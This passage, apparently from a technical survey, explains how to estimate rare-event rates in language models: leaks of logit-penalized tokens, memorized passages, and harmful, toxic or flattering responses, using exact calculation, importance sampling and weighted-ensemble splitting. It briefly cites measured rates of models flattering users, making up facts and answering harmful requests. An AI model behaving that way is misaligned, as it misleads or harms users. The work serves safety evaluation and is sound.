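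The formula assumes ordinary sampling, since top-p or min-p applied after the penalty can remove different tokens at different values of *b*. It also doesn't give the per-step leak rate, which depends on text that follows a leak. The sample still has to include the confident contexts. A ban makes the model continue past them but doesn't make it reach the first one more often.

### Strings of several tokens

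For a string of several tokens, the software can calculate the probability that the string begins at any given position. It reads the probability of the first token, appends that token to a copy of the context, reads the probability of the second token, and so on. The product of these probabilities is the chance that the whole string comes next. When a penalty applies, each factor is the token's probability after the penalty.

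Summing the products over all positions gives the expected number of appearances in that one series of tokens. This number is never lower than the probability of at least one such appearance, so it can serve as a cautious estimate of the per-sequence rate. If the string cannot overlap with a copy of itself, stopping the sum at the first appearance gives the exact per-sequence rate.

Re and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2, without a penalty, using 7,647 phrases of one to six words from English reading texts. With 4,000 generations, the calculation estimated the expected count with a relative standard error of at most 20% for 79.7% of the phrases, compared with 11.4% for direct counting. Phrases of seven or more tokens did not appear even in four million generations, but the calculation still gave an estimate for them. Scoring a phrase of *k* tokens takes about *k* extra token evaluations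 per position, including one to check that the last word has ended.

The gain persisted after allowing for the extra computation. Among the 4,149 phrases for which Re and colleagues could compare the two methods, the calculation took a median of 0.79% of the computation that counting would take. The reduction was largest for the rarest phrases. For phrases that appeared between one and ten times per text, the calculation took slightly more computation than counting.

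Most of the benefit comes from scoring the whole phrase in advance. A simpler version averages only over the last token of a match, so it contributes nothing until the model has produced the earlier tokens by chance. For single words, this version lowered the variance by less than 1%, probably because a word counts as complete only once the next token shows that it has ended.

These results are for phrases in ordinary text from an unpenalized model. Under a penalty, the gain should again depend on how unevenly the leaks are spread over contexts, and it could be far smaller for a phrase that appears mostly when a user asks for it.

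### Other spellings of the same string

The calculation covers only one way of splitting the text into tokens, normally the standard one that the tokenizer produces. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) notes that the number of alternatives grows exponentially with the length of the text. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025) points out that softmax gives each alternative a probability above zero, though typically a small one.

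Adding up the probabilities of all the spellings exactly is impractical for long strings. *Where is the signal in tokenization space?* (2024) proves that the problem is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula. Researchers therefore estimate the total by drawing spellings at random and reweighting them, as *You should evaluate your language model on marginal likelihood over tokenisations* (2021) proposed.

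In unpenalized models, alternative tokenizations seem to add little probability. Chirkova, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023) found in *Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?* that including them changed a text's log-likelihood by no more than 0.5% in most cases, and by more for text with long, complex words. However, a small percentage change in log-likelihood can be a large change in probability. For a string with a probability of one in a million, 0.5% of the log-likelihood corresponds to a 7% change in probability. For a long text with a log-likelihood of −1,000, it corresponds to a factor of about 150.

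More accurate estimates for long texts may be possible. *Stochastic Estimation of Transduced Language Models* (2026) studies a related problem, in which a fixed rule converts a model's output into another form and many outputs can give the same result. For a paragraph scored with GPT-2, the estimated log-probability had a standard deviation of 3.23 between runs with one sampling method, which is a factor of about 25 in probability. A method that kept a varied set of distinct candidates reduced the standard deviation to 0.20, or about 22% in probability.

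None of these studies penalized the standard spelling, and a penalty could reverse their main finding. In the invented example of the respelled name, a penalty of 20 made the first piece of an unusual split hundreds of times as likely as the standard token. Calculating the leak rate from the standard token alone would then miss most of the leaks.

A developer can score every spelling of a short word separately and add up the expected counts, since a four-letter word has at most eight spellings. For longer strings, Re and colleagues calculate the standard spelling's contribution and count the other spellings in the generated text. The total remains unbiased, but the counted part is as imprecise as any direct count of rare events.

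### The probability of reciting a known passage

Scoring a fixed string is also a standard way to measure memorization. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) splits a training passage into a beginning and an ending, gives the model the beginning, and multiplies the probabilities of the ending's tokens. Because the whole passage is already known, the model can score it in a single pass without generating anything.

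If the result is *p*, the number of attempts needed to see the passage at least once with probability *P* is ln(1 − *P*) / ln(1 − *p*). One 50-token ending had a probability of 16.2% with top-k sampling at *k* = 40, so a user would have a 95% chance of seeing it within 17 attempts. Greedy decoding never produces it, because one of its tokens is only the second most probable at that position.

Hayes and colleagues also checked the calculation by generating 1,000 outputs from the open model Pythia 6.9B for each of 250 Wikipedia passages. The observed frequencies matched the calculated ones. This supports the use of calculated probabilities in general, although the test involved no penalty and its precision was limited by the 1,000 outputs per passage. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) applies the same calculation to books and treats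 a passage as extracted if its probability exceeds a chosen threshold.

The calculation also works with a penalty. Suppose a memorized passage contains one penalized word, to which the model gives a probability of 0.999. A penalty of *b* = 5 lowers that to 0.87, which reduces the probability of reciting the whole passage by only 13%. A penalty of *b* = 10 lowers the word's probability to 0.043 and reduces the passage's probability by about 96%.

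This gives the leak rate for one prompt and one exact continuation. A single pass is not enough to cover slightly altered versions of the passage, which may matter just as much. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) explains that there are far too many continuations within a few edits of the passage to score one by one. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) instead searches for the most probable near-matches and adds up their probabilities. The total is a lower bound because any near-matches the search misses could only increase it.

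Such a bound can be far too low when the probability is spread over many continuations. Boyd and colleagues used a similar search to estimate when a given token would next appear in GPT-2's output. When the search looked only four tokens ahead, its median error was 82%, compared with 13% for their sampling method. A search should do better on memorized text, where a few continuations hold most of the probability.

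### Access to the probabilities, and forbidden meanings

All these calculations require the next-token probabilities at every step, after any penalty, temperature and truncation. Anyone who runs an open model can record them. Re and colleagues note that their method does not work through an interface that returns only generated text. A service that lists probabilities for only the few most likely tokens gives partial information. The list will usually include the forbidden tokens at confident steps, but a developer also needs to know whether the probabilities are from before or after the penalty.

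Full access to the model is not enough to calculate the leak rate of a forbidden meaning. A meaning has no list of tokens whose probabilities one could add up, and a judge may need the complete text to recognize it. In principle, the right quantity to calculate at each step is the probability that the text will eventually express the meaning, which before the first token is the leak rate itself. Yang and colleagues point out that calculating this probability requires summing over all possible continuations, of which GPT-2 has about 10⁴⁷ for ten tokens.

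One can train a predictor to approximate it, but the benefit so far is modest. Re and colleagues did this for a readability score, which also depends on the complete text, by adding predictors to an existing method from Dorman and colleagues. The variance fell by a median of 12%, equivalent to adding about 0.9 million generations to the experiment's 6.7 million. Yang and colleagues counted occurrences of their third kind of event, a high score from a profanity classifier, without attempting such a calculation. With 512,000 outputs from GPT-2, the relative standard error was 15% for an event with a probability of 8.6 × 10⁻⁵. That event was more than 20,000 times as common as the rarest token they measured in the same model.

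## Importance sampling: making leaks common and reweighting them

Adding up probabilities removes the randomness of each draw, but the model still has to reach the confident contexts by chance. Importance sampling draws text from a different distribution, called the proposal, in which leaks are more common, and then weights each sample to correct for the difference. It only requires checking whether each finished text contains a leak, so it works for forbidden strings and meanings as well as tokens. How well it works depends almost entirely on the proposal. The obvious proposal for a logit penalty is the same model without the penalty, but this helps much less than one might expect.

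### The estimator

Let *P*(*y*) be the probability that the penalized model generates a complete text *y*, and *G*(*y*) the probability that the proposal does. The importance weight of the text is *w*(*y*) = *P*(*y*) / *G*(*y*). The developer draws *n* texts from the proposal, adds up the weights of those that contain a leak, and divides by *n*:

estimate of *q* = (1/*n*) Σᵢ *w*(*y*ᵢ) · *I*(*y*ᵢ),

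where *I*(*y*) is 1 if *y* contains a leak and 0 otherwise. If the proposal generates a certain leaking text 1,000 times as often as the penalized model, each appearance counts as a thousandth of a leak.

The estimate is unbiased because each leaking text contributes *G*(*y*) × *P*(*y*) / *G*(*y*) = *P*(*y*) to the expected value, and these contributions add up to the per-sequence leak rate *q*.

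This cancellation works only if *G*(*y*) is above zero for every leaking text that the penalized model can generate, which statisticians call the support condition. A proposal with a hard ban fails it completely because it never leaks, so the estimate is always zero. Truncation can break the condition less visibly. With a top-p rule of 0.95, for example, an unpenalized proposal can continue "Once upon a" only with " time". It can never write "Once upon a midnight" and then leak later, although the penalized model can. It is safer to turn truncation off in the proposal and apply it only when calculating *P*(*y*). Texts that the penalized model cannot produce then get a weight of zero.

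In the ideal proposal, every text leaks, and each leaking text has probability *P*(*y*) / *q*. All the weights then equal *q*, and a single sample gives the exact answer. Building this proposal requires already knowing *q*, but a good proposal approximates it by leaking often and producing the different kinds of leak in the same proportions as the penalized model.

The choice of proposal distribution matters even in simple problems. *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025), a textbook, estimates the average of a standard normal variable among values of 5 or more. Only about one in 3.5 million draws from the normal distribution reaches 5, so sampling from it directly takes billions of draws. A proposal that starts at 5 and falls off at a similar rate to the normal curve gives a comparable result with very few draws.

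### Two sources of error

Yang and colleagues split the variance of the estimate into two parts. If *g* is the probability that a text from the proposal contains a leak, the square of the relative standard error is

(1/*n*) × [(1 − *g*)/*g* + *D*/*g*].

The first part, event scarcity, shrinks as the proposal leaks more often. The second, weight dispersion, depends on how much the proposal distorts the mix of leaks, which *D* measures. *D* is the average of (*r* − 1)² over the proposal's leaks, where *r* is a text's share of all leaks under the penalized model divided by its share of leaks under the proposal. *D* is zero when the two mixes match.

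Direct sampling is the special case where *g* equals *q* and *D* is zero, so the formula reduces to the usual (1 − *q*) / (*nq*). A proposal that leaks half the time, with the right mix of leaks, needs only 100 samples for a relative standard error of 10%, however small *q* is.

A proposal with the wrong mix of leaks can require far more samples. Suppose the penalized model leaks in two equally common ways, but only one in 1,000 of the proposal's leaks is of the second kind. *D* is then about 249, and 10% precision takes about 50,000 samples. A developer who drew only 100 would get about 50 leaks, most likely all of the first kind, and would report about half the true rate.

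A good mix is harder to achieve for long texts, because a text's weight is the product of one ratio per token. If each token multiplied the weight by 0.9 or 1.1 with equal probability, the weights of 500-token texts would still average 1, but their variance would be about 144.

### Switching off the penalty

Suppose the proposal is the same model without the penalty. At a step with forbidden mass *m*ₜ, the penalty multiplies the probability of each forbidden token by *e*⁻ᵇ, and softmax then divides every probability by their new total, 1 − *m*ₜ(1 − *e*⁻ᵇ). An allowed token therefore multiplies the weight by one over that total, and a forbidden token by *e*⁻ᵇ over that total. For a text with *N* forbidden tokens, the weight is

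*w* = *e*⁻ᵇᴺ / Πₜ [1 − *m*ₜ(1 − *e*⁻ᵇ)].

The software needs only the forbidden mass at each step, which it computes anyway while generating the text. The formula assumes no truncation and a temperature of 1. At other temperatures, *b* and *m*ₜ change as described earlier.

In the two-context example with *b* = 10, each step multiplies the weight by one of four factors:

| What happens at the step | Probability without the penalty | Factor in the weight |
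|---|---|---|
| Leak at a confident step | 0.9999 | 0.31 |
| No leak at a confident step | 0.0001 | 6,900 |
| Leak at an ordinary step | 0.000001 | 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| No leak at an ordinary step | 0.999999 | 1.000001 |

To estimate the per-step leak rate, we can treat each step as a separate sample if we again assume, for simplicity, that the penalty does not change the contexts. The unpenalized model leaks at 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ of steps, 3.5 times as often as the penalized one. About one in eleven of the unpenalized model's leaks comes from an ordinary step and adds almost nothing to the estimate. Reaching a precision of 10% takes about 10 million steps, compared with 32 million when counting leaks under the penalty.

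Averaging the residual probabilities gives the same gain of 3.2, and the two methods also match at *b* = 20. Switching off the penalty makes a leak nearly certain once the model reaches a confident step, but it does not make such steps more common.

For whole generations, importance sampling can be worse than direct sampling. An example is the earlier text with four opportunities to write a name, each with a forbidden mass of 0.9999, where a penalty of 10 leaves a 78% chance of at least one leak. The weight needs to cover only the steps up to the first leak, because later steps multiply it by factors that average 1 and so add only noise. The table omits the ordinary steps because they hardly matter here.

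| First leak | Probability without the penalty | Weight | Contribution to *q* |
|---|---|---|---|
| First opportunity | 0.9999 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Second | 10⁻⁴ | 2,100 | 0.21 |
| Third | 10⁻⁸ | 1.5 × 10⁷ | 0.15 |
| Fourth | 10⁻¹² | 1.0 × 10¹¹ | 0.10 |

The contributions add up to the correct 0.78, but more than half of the total comes from texts that the proposal hardly ever produces. A sample of 1,000 has a 90% chance of containing only leaks at the first opportunity, in which case the estimate is 0.31. If one text from the second row turns up, the estimate jumps to about 2.5, which is impossible for a probability. Counting leaks in 100 texts generated with the penalty on would give the rate to within about 5%.

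Mixing the two models avoids the huge weights. Angell and colleagues use a proposal that, at each step, averages the two models' probabilities, with weight *α* on the model under study and 1 − *α* on the substitute. No token's ratio can exceed 1/*α*, and the support condition always holds. With *α* = 0.5, passing a confident step without a leak multiplies the weight by 2 instead of 6,900, and the four-opportunity example needs only about 70 texts for 10% precision. Mixing does not make the model more likely to reach the first confident step.

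### Proposals that change the contexts

A proposal for a forbidden token only has to reach contexts where a leak would be likely, without the leak itself occurring, because the software can calculate the residual probability in any context it reaches. If a proposal made confident steps 1,000 times as common, raising them to one step in 100, each would have a weight of 0.001. Averaging the weight times the residual probability would then reach 10% precision in about 10,000 steps instead of 10 million.

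A developer who knows what kind of prompt causes leaks can include more of those prompts in the test and reweight the results. In an earlier example, one prompt in 1,000 leaks 10% of the time and the others never do. If half of the test prompts come from the leaking group, each of those has a weight of 0.002 and each of the others a weight of about 2. Measuring the leak rate to within 10% then takes about 1,900 generations, compared with a million by direct sampling. The test still counts unexpected leaks from the other group, but it includes only half as many prompts from that group as a direct sample of the same size. The developer also needs a reliable figure for how common the leaking prompts are in real use, because if that figure is wrong by a factor of two, the estimate will be too.

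#### Random inputs

Earlier work let an algorithm search for the inputs. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, used transformers with one, two and four layers and random inputs of eight kinds, such as hexadecimal characters or English words in random order. They estimated how often a given token would be the model's most likely next token. This resembles the leak rate of a penalized model under greedy decoding, which is the share of prompts that leak.

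For each model and kind of input, Wu and Hilton picked 256 tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵ and measured their true probabilities on 4.3 billion random inputs. Each method could run the model only about 65,000 times, so direct sampling would almost never have found the token. Two importance-sampling methods oversampled inputs that raised the token's logit. Two others, called activation extrapolation, fitted a distribution to the model's internal activations or logits on ordinary inputs and extended it into the tail. Both importance-sampling methods outperformed both extrapolation methods, and the simpler extrapolation method barely improved on guessing the same value for every token.

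Importance sampling can work here only if the search finds at least one input that produces the token. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), where Wu and Hilton did this research, gives the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash. Finding an input with a particular hash is infeasible, but the probability of that hash is easy to work out by treating the output as random.

Wu and Hilton's score for comparing methods is infinite when an estimate is zero, so they first adjusted each method's estimates with a fitted formula. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that fitting the formula requires the true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice. They also report that importance sampling often returns zero for the rarest tokens. The better extrapolation method avoids zeros but tends to overestimate rare events,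 which a cautious developer might prefer.

The approach is hard to apply to real users because the weights require the probability of every input. Wu and Hilton knew these probabilities because they drew each input token independently from a fixed list, but no formula gives the probability of a real user's prompt.

#### Harmful responses to a fixed prompt

Angell and colleagues estimated how often a model responds harmfully to a fixed prompt. Their proposals were variants of the model more prone to harmful responses. Besides mixing in the original model, a proposal could switch to it completely after a set number of tokens, after which each token multiplies the weight by exactly 1.

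Importance sampling needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling. For probabilities around 10⁻⁴, 500 samples were enough for a useful estimate, while 500 ordinary outputs would have only a 5% chance of containing even one harmful output. The experiments also covered two milder faults, flattering the user and making up facts, with 20 prompts each. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as direct sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for flattery, the rarer fault.

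A proposal that produces the event more often is not always better. Stronger variants produced harmful responses more often, but their text was less like the original model's, and the weights varied more. Angell and colleagues therefore chose the settings that best matched the ideal proposal on a tenth of the harmful requests, then used that one proposal for all the harmful requests.

The evidence is weakest for the rarest events because the reference values came from the 10,000 ordinary outputs per request. Ten harmful outputs among 10,000 give a 95% interval from about 0.5 to 1.8 per 1,000, and at a rate of 10⁻⁴ we would expect only one harmful output. The comparison also left out requests with no harmful output in the reference sample, so near 10⁻⁴ the remaining reference values are too high on average.

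For one request about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, the estimate was 5 × 10⁻¹² for Phi-4 and zero for Qwen2.5-7B. The Phi-4 rate is too small to confirm by sampling the model directly and counting harmful responses. The zero probably means that none of the proposal's samples counted as harmful, so Qwen2.5-7B's true rate may still be above zero.

#### Trained proposals for rare tokens

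Yang and colleagues could check much smaller probabilities because they had the calculated single-token reference values described in the previous section. They trained a separate proposal for each event to make the event more common while limiting how far the proposal moved from the original model. This addresses both parts of the variance formula. The training required no examples of the event.

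They measured how many samples each method needed for 95% of its estimates to be within a factor of ten of the true value. These are some of the results for GPT-2 Small, with averages over ten tokens in the first two rows:

| Event | Probability | Direct sampling | Trained proposal | Saving in computing time, with training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One token, in 50 tokens of text | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 92 million | 1,100 | 950-fold |
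| One token, in 10 tokens | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 87 million | 350 | 1,750-fold |
| "the", "was", "connect" in that order | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.4 million | 1,150 | 35-fold |
| The same three words in any order | 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 800,000 | 4,100 | 11-fold |
| "the", "was", "people" in that order | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 29,000 | 260 | None (2.4 times slower) |

For single tokens with probabilities below 10⁻⁷, the saving averaged more than 800-fold, including training time. In the first row, that means about 37 minutes on one graphics processor instead of 25 days. Savings were smaller for combinations of words, because the proposal has to cover many different ways of producing them. For combinations with probabilities of about one in 10,000 or higher, training took more time than it saved. The weighted-ensemble method of Liu and colleagues needs no trained proposal, so it avoids this training time.

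After training, even 128 samples were enough to roughly estimate token probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁷. The 95th-percentile error averaged 1.2 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 15. That is accurate enough to distinguish a leak rate of one in 100 million from one in 100,000, but not to show whether a larger penalty has halved the rate.

One variant of the method is similar to switching off a penalty, because its proposal could only add a fixed number to each token's logit, the same at every step. It saved fewer samples than the full method at every accuracy level shown, on both GPT-2 and Gemma-2. On Gemma-2, it needed more samples than direct sampling to estimate how often a profanity classifier gives high scores when the accuracy requirement was strict. This is expected because a fixed shift cannot adapt to the context, although these shifts were learned and could change every token's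 logit.

In principle, the full method also works for a penalized model. The penalized model supplies *P*(*y*), and the proposal can be any variant, with or without the penalty. But nobody seems to have tested this, and the published events differ from leaks. Each model had a single prompt, "Once upon a time" for GPT-2 and "Tell me a story" for Gemma-2, and generated at most 50 tokens. If most leaks occur because a user has asked for the forbidden word, a proposal trained on a neutral prompt will hardly ever reach the contexts where they occur.

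### Why a high effective sample size can mislead

Developers usually check a set of weighted samples by calculating the effective sample size,

(Σ*w*)² / Σ*w*².

The effective sample size equals the number of samples when all the weights are the same, and it falls toward 1 when a single weight dominates. For a leak rate, the formula should include only the leaking samples, because the others add nothing to the estimate. *Importance Sampling and its Optimality for Stochastic Simulation Models* (2017) found that a version tailored to the event was a good warning sign of a poor estimate, while the general version could be close to 1 even when the estimate was good.

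A low effective sample size reliably signals a problem, but according to *Advances in Importance Sampling* (2021), a high one does not necessarily mean that the method is working. In the four-opportunity example, 90% of samples of 1,000 texts contain only texts that leak at the first opportunity, all with the same weight. The effective sample size is then 1,000, the maximum, but the estimate is 0.31 instead of 0.78. When a single text leaks at the second opportunity, the effective sample size falls to 1.3, so the warning appears only once the sample includes some of the missing leaks.

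The formula uses only the weights of the sampled texts and, as *Beyond Effective Sample Size* (2026) points out, ignores where those samples lie. *Mode Collapse Is Cheap to Detect* (2026) gives an extreme example, using a distribution with eight separate clusters. A proposal that matched one cluster exactly and ignored the others had an effective sample size of 98% to 99.6% of the maximum, although it missed 87% of the probability. Trained proposals that covered two of the eight clusters reached 91% to 96.5% of the maximum and missed 78% to 87% of the probability. The clusters were made of numbers, not texts, but the formula has the same limitation for any kind of sample.

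For rare leaks, the error can be far larger. Suppose a developer trains a proposal on ordinary prompts, and it makes leaks common at the ordinary steps of the two-context example but never reaches a confident step. The weights could be almost equal and the effective sample size close to its maximum, yet with *b* = 10 the estimated per-step leak rate would be about 69,000 times too low, the same error as in a small sample with no confident steps.

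Yang and colleagues likewise note that, in their own method, leaks the sample has not found can make *D* arbitrarily large while the measured effective sample size stays high, so they used the effective sample size only as a rough guide during training. When training restrained the proposal too little, the proposal concentrated on a few ways of producing the event, and the estimates were far too low.

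In a preliminary test, they also used a proposal trained to produce the token " connect" for wider events that included other tokens, and the error grew as they added alternatives. A penalized name poses the same problem, because a proposal trained on the standard token could miss the unusual spellings that may account for most leaks under a large penalty.

Common measures of accuracy can also hide underestimates. Squared relative error, for example, is 1 for an estimate of zero but 81 for an estimate ten times too high. In one of Yang and colleagues' comparisons, the estimates for a token with a probability near 10⁻¹⁰ were the most scattered and mostly too low, yet by this measure they showed the largest improvement over direct sampling. Yang and colleagues therefore measured errors in orders of magnitude and treated an estimate of zero as an infinite error.

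The average weight over all samples, with and without leaks, provides a second check. It should be 1 if the proposal covers everything the penalized model can generate. In the four-opportunity example, the average in most samples is 0.31, so more than two thirds of the probability is missing. But if the missing texts together have a probability of one in a million, their absence changes the average by only a millionth, which is too small to notice.

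An estimate from importance sampling is therefore best read as the rate of the kinds of leak that sampling from the proposal can find. Several proposals, each built around a different type of prompt or spelling, may uncover more kinds. A direct count of leaks in *n* generations with the penalty on can also expose a large omission, but by the rule of three it has a 95% chance of including at least one missing leak only if such leaks occur in at least 3/*n* of generations.

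## Splitting and Markov chain methods: steering samples toward rare contexts

Unlike importance sampling, which changes the model that writes the text, splitting keeps the original model and changes how much computing time each partial text receives. It copies partial texts that seem to be heading toward the rare event, drops some of the others, and adjusts the weights so that the estimate stays unbiased. Transition path sampling, a Markov chain method, repeatedly rewrites the ends of complete texts. Both approaches depend on some sign that a text is getting closer to the event, but a penalized word may appear without one.

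### One in a million in three stages

Suppose a model writes stories, and the forbidden output is the name of a football captain. One story in 100 turns to football, one in 100 of those turns to the captain's club, and one in 100 of those names the captain. The name then appears in one story in a million. Splitting estimates this probability in stages:

1. The software starts 10,000 stories, each with a weight of 1/10,000, and runs each one until it turns to football or ends. About 100 turn to football.
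2. It makes 100 copies of each of those and divides the weight among them, so each copy has a weight of one in a million. It continues the copies until they reach the club or end. About 100 reach it.
3. It copies these 100 times each in the same way and lets the copies finish. About 100 of them name the captain, each with a weight of 10⁻⁸.

The weights add up to 10⁻⁶, the correct probability. The relative standard error is about 10% for each stage and about 17% for the three combined. This method uses 30,000 complete or partial stories, while direct sampling would need about 34 million complete stories for the same precision.

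This calculation assumes that all stories at the same stage have the same chance of reaching the next stage. If only one of the 100 football stories could lead to the club, the estimate would depend mostly on whether that story happened to appear in the first stage. Copying that story 100 times would not reduce this part of the error.

The method is much older than language models. *Interpretable Causal Discovery via Causal-Effect Constraints* (2026), which applies it to a statistical problem, cites a 1951 paper by Kahn and Harris. In the adaptive version, the software chooses the stages during the run by scoring each sample's progress toward the event and setting the next threshold from those scores. *Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (2025), an application to financial derivatives, requires every outcome that counts as the event to reach the final threshold, although other outcomes may reach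 it too. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) similarly breaks the problem into intermediate events of increasing severity, for models whose internal workings the tester can't see.

### Weighted ensembles

Liu and colleagues adapted a form of splitting from molecular simulation, called the weighted ensemble. It keeps a fixed number of partial texts, *N*, and redistributes them at regular checkpoints. All *N* texts start from the same prompt with a weight of 1/*N*. At each checkpoint the software does the following:

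1. **Extend.** The original model continues every partial text up to the checkpoint. The weights stay the same.
2. **Group.** The software sorts the partial texts into groups that should differ in their chances of reaching the event.
3. **Copy or drop.** It divides the *N* places about equally among the groups that contain any texts. Within each group, it fills the places by drawing texts at random in proportion to their weights. It can draw the same text several times and another not at all.
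4. **Reweight.** Each text drawn gets an equal share of its group's total weight.

After the last checkpoint, the model finishes the texts and the software adds up the weights of those in which the event occurred.

For example, suppose eight texts each have a weight of 1/8 and only one looks promising. The promising text and the group of seven others get four places each. The promising text becomes four copies with weights of 1/32 each, and four draws from the other seven get weights of 7/32 each. The weights still add up to 1, but half of the computing time now goes to a group with an eighth of the probability.

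The estimate is unbiased because one quantity, *S*, keeps the same expected value throughout the run. Let *v* be the probability that a given partial text will eventually reach the event, and let *S* be the sum of weight times *v* over all partial texts. At the start, *S* is the probability to be estimated. Extending a text leaves its *v* unchanged on average, because the model's own continuations define *v*. Redistribution also leaves *S* unchanged on average. A text with weight *w* in a group with total weight *W* and *n* places gets *n* × *w*/*W* copies on average, each with weight *W*/*n*, so its expected total weight is still *w*. At the end, *v* is 1 for texts with the event and 0 for the rest, so *S* is the estimate.

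The argument holds for any rule for forming the groups, even one that depends on everything generated so far, as long as each occupied group keeps at least one place.

The grouping does determine the variance. When the software redistributes a group with total weight *W* over *n* places, it adds a variance of

*W*² / *n* × *V*,

where *V* is the variance of *v* within the group. If all texts in a group have the same chance of reaching the event, it doesn't matter which ones the software keeps. If one of the seven unpromising texts in the example was in fact the only route to the event, it would have a 54% chance of disappearing. The grouping variable does not have to predict *v* accurately, but it has to keep texts with very different values of *v* apart. A second part of the variance comes from the randomness of the continuations, and a good grouping lowers that as well, because it sends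 more samples where the outcome is most uncertain.

### Results on toxic stories

Liu and colleagues tested the method on TinyStories-33M, a small model trained on children's stories, without a logit penalty. They estimated the probability that a toxicity classifier would score a generated story above a threshold. For one prompt, about a girl who finds a huge cabinet, direct sampling of 1,048,576 stories gave a probability of 1.24 × 10⁻⁵. They then used each method to make repeated estimates from 14,336 stories.

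They tried two signals for the grouping. One was the toxicity score of the partial story, which is not very informative at first because a short beginning is rarely toxic yet. The other was the model's internal activations, which they sorted into clusters of similar vectors. The best versions used activations for the early checkpoints and switched to the toxicity score at the eighth.

| Method | Average estimate | Standard deviation between runs | Efficiency relative to direct sampling |
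|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted ensemble, layer 4 activations, then score | 1.29 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.00 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.16 |
| Weighted ensemble, layer 3 and final-layer activations, then score | 1.25 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.07 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.02 |
| Weighted ensemble, score only | 1.86 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.79 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.38 |
| Weighted ensemble, random groups | 2.14 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.00 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.18 |
| Twisted sequential Monte Carlo | 1.37 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.31 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.47 |
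| Importance sampling (Angell and colleagues' method) | 1.67 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.72 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.62 |

The last two efficiencies exclude the computation used for training. They are calculated here from the reported standard deviations, using the formula that reproduces the other four.

A twofold gain is modest. A single run with the best grouping still had a relative standard error of about 160%, and reducing that to 10% would take about 3.7 million stories instead of 8 million. The choice of activations also mattered a lot. A similar grouping, based on layer 3 activations alone before the switch, had an efficiency of 1.01, no better than direct sampling. Without a reference value, a developer can't easily tell in advance which grouping will work well. Across prompts, Liu and colleagues found the final layer's activations, averaged over all tokens so far, comparatively reliable.

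The reference value is based on only 13 toxic stories, so its 95% interval runs from about 0.7 to 2.1 × 10⁻⁵. The average estimates are therefore less informative than they look, even though the second grouping's average came within 1% of the reference value.

The usual diagnostics would also have misled a developer here. With the best grouping, 77% of the finished stories were toxic and the effective sample size was about 750, which would suggest an error of around 4% if the stories were independent. But many probably grew from copies of the same few beginnings, which the formula for effective sample size doesn't account for. Random grouping had the highest effective sample size, 4,085, and the worst estimates. About 91% of its runs returned zero. Its estimate is still unbiased in theory, because the few runs that find the event overestimate its probability enough to compensate, but a developer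 who makes only one run will probably get zero.

### Twisted sequential Monte Carlo and a larger model

Sequential Monte Carlo also extends a population of partial texts, repeatedly copying some and dropping others. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues developed a "twisted" version for language models in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024), focusing on properties that only the complete text determines. At each step, the method aims for the mix of partial texts you would get by collecting complete texts with the property and cutting them off at that point. It does this with a learned "twist" function, which scores each partial text by how likely the completed text is to have the property.

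A perfect twist function would make the method extremely efficient, but Yang and colleagues point out that learning a twist function for a yes-or-no event depends on having texts in which the event occurred. At a leak rate of one in 100 million, those texts are very hard to find, which is the problem the method was meant to solve.

Liu and colleagues also compared the methods on Llama-3.1-8B, using harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark. They ran each method five times, with 1,024 responses per run. The table gives the error of the average estimate relative to a direct count of 10,000 responses. The last column gives the standard error expected from direct sampling with the same number of responses, calculated from the reference rates.

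| Request category | Reference rate | Twisted sequential Monte Carlo | Importance sampling | Weighted ensemble, activations then score | Direct sampling (expected) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 2.6% | 54% | 31% | 14% | 9% |
| Hate and harassment | 3.8% | 79% | 44% | 16% | 7% |
| Illegal goods | 0.25% | 100% | 129% | 26% | 28% |

The weighted ensemble did best of the three specialized methods in every category, but it did not clearly beat simple counting. This is unsurprising, because an event that occurs in 3% of responses needs no special method. The experiment shows that the weighted ensemble can run on a modern model of moderate size and that it took less time than the methods that train something first. The experiment provides no evidence about events with a probability of one in a million.

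A stronger argument for the weighted ensemble is that it can reuse the same texts to estimate the probabilities of several events. In another story experiment, Liu and colleagues set up each method for a toxicity threshold of 5, then lowered the threshold to 3 without generating new stories, which raised the reference probability from 4.4 × 10⁻⁵ to 2.9 × 10⁻⁴. The error of twisted sequential Monte Carlo grew from 7.5% to 61%, and that of importance sampling from 3% to 58%. At the new threshold, weighted ensembles that used activations had errors of 1% to 2%, and the one that used only the score had an error of 14%. A proposal trained on the first event may almost never produce the texts that the wider definition adds, while the weighted ensemble always draws from the original model.

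A developer who discovers a new spelling of a forbidden name after the run could therefore search the saved texts for it and still get an unbiased estimate. The estimate may not be precise, because the groups were not chosen with that spelling in mind.

### Transition path sampling

Dorman and colleagues start from a complete text and change it step by step. The software picks a random position, discards everything after it and has the model write a new ending. It then compares the new text's score *s*′ with the old score *s* and accepts the change with probability

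min(1, exp(*β*(*s*′ − *s*))).

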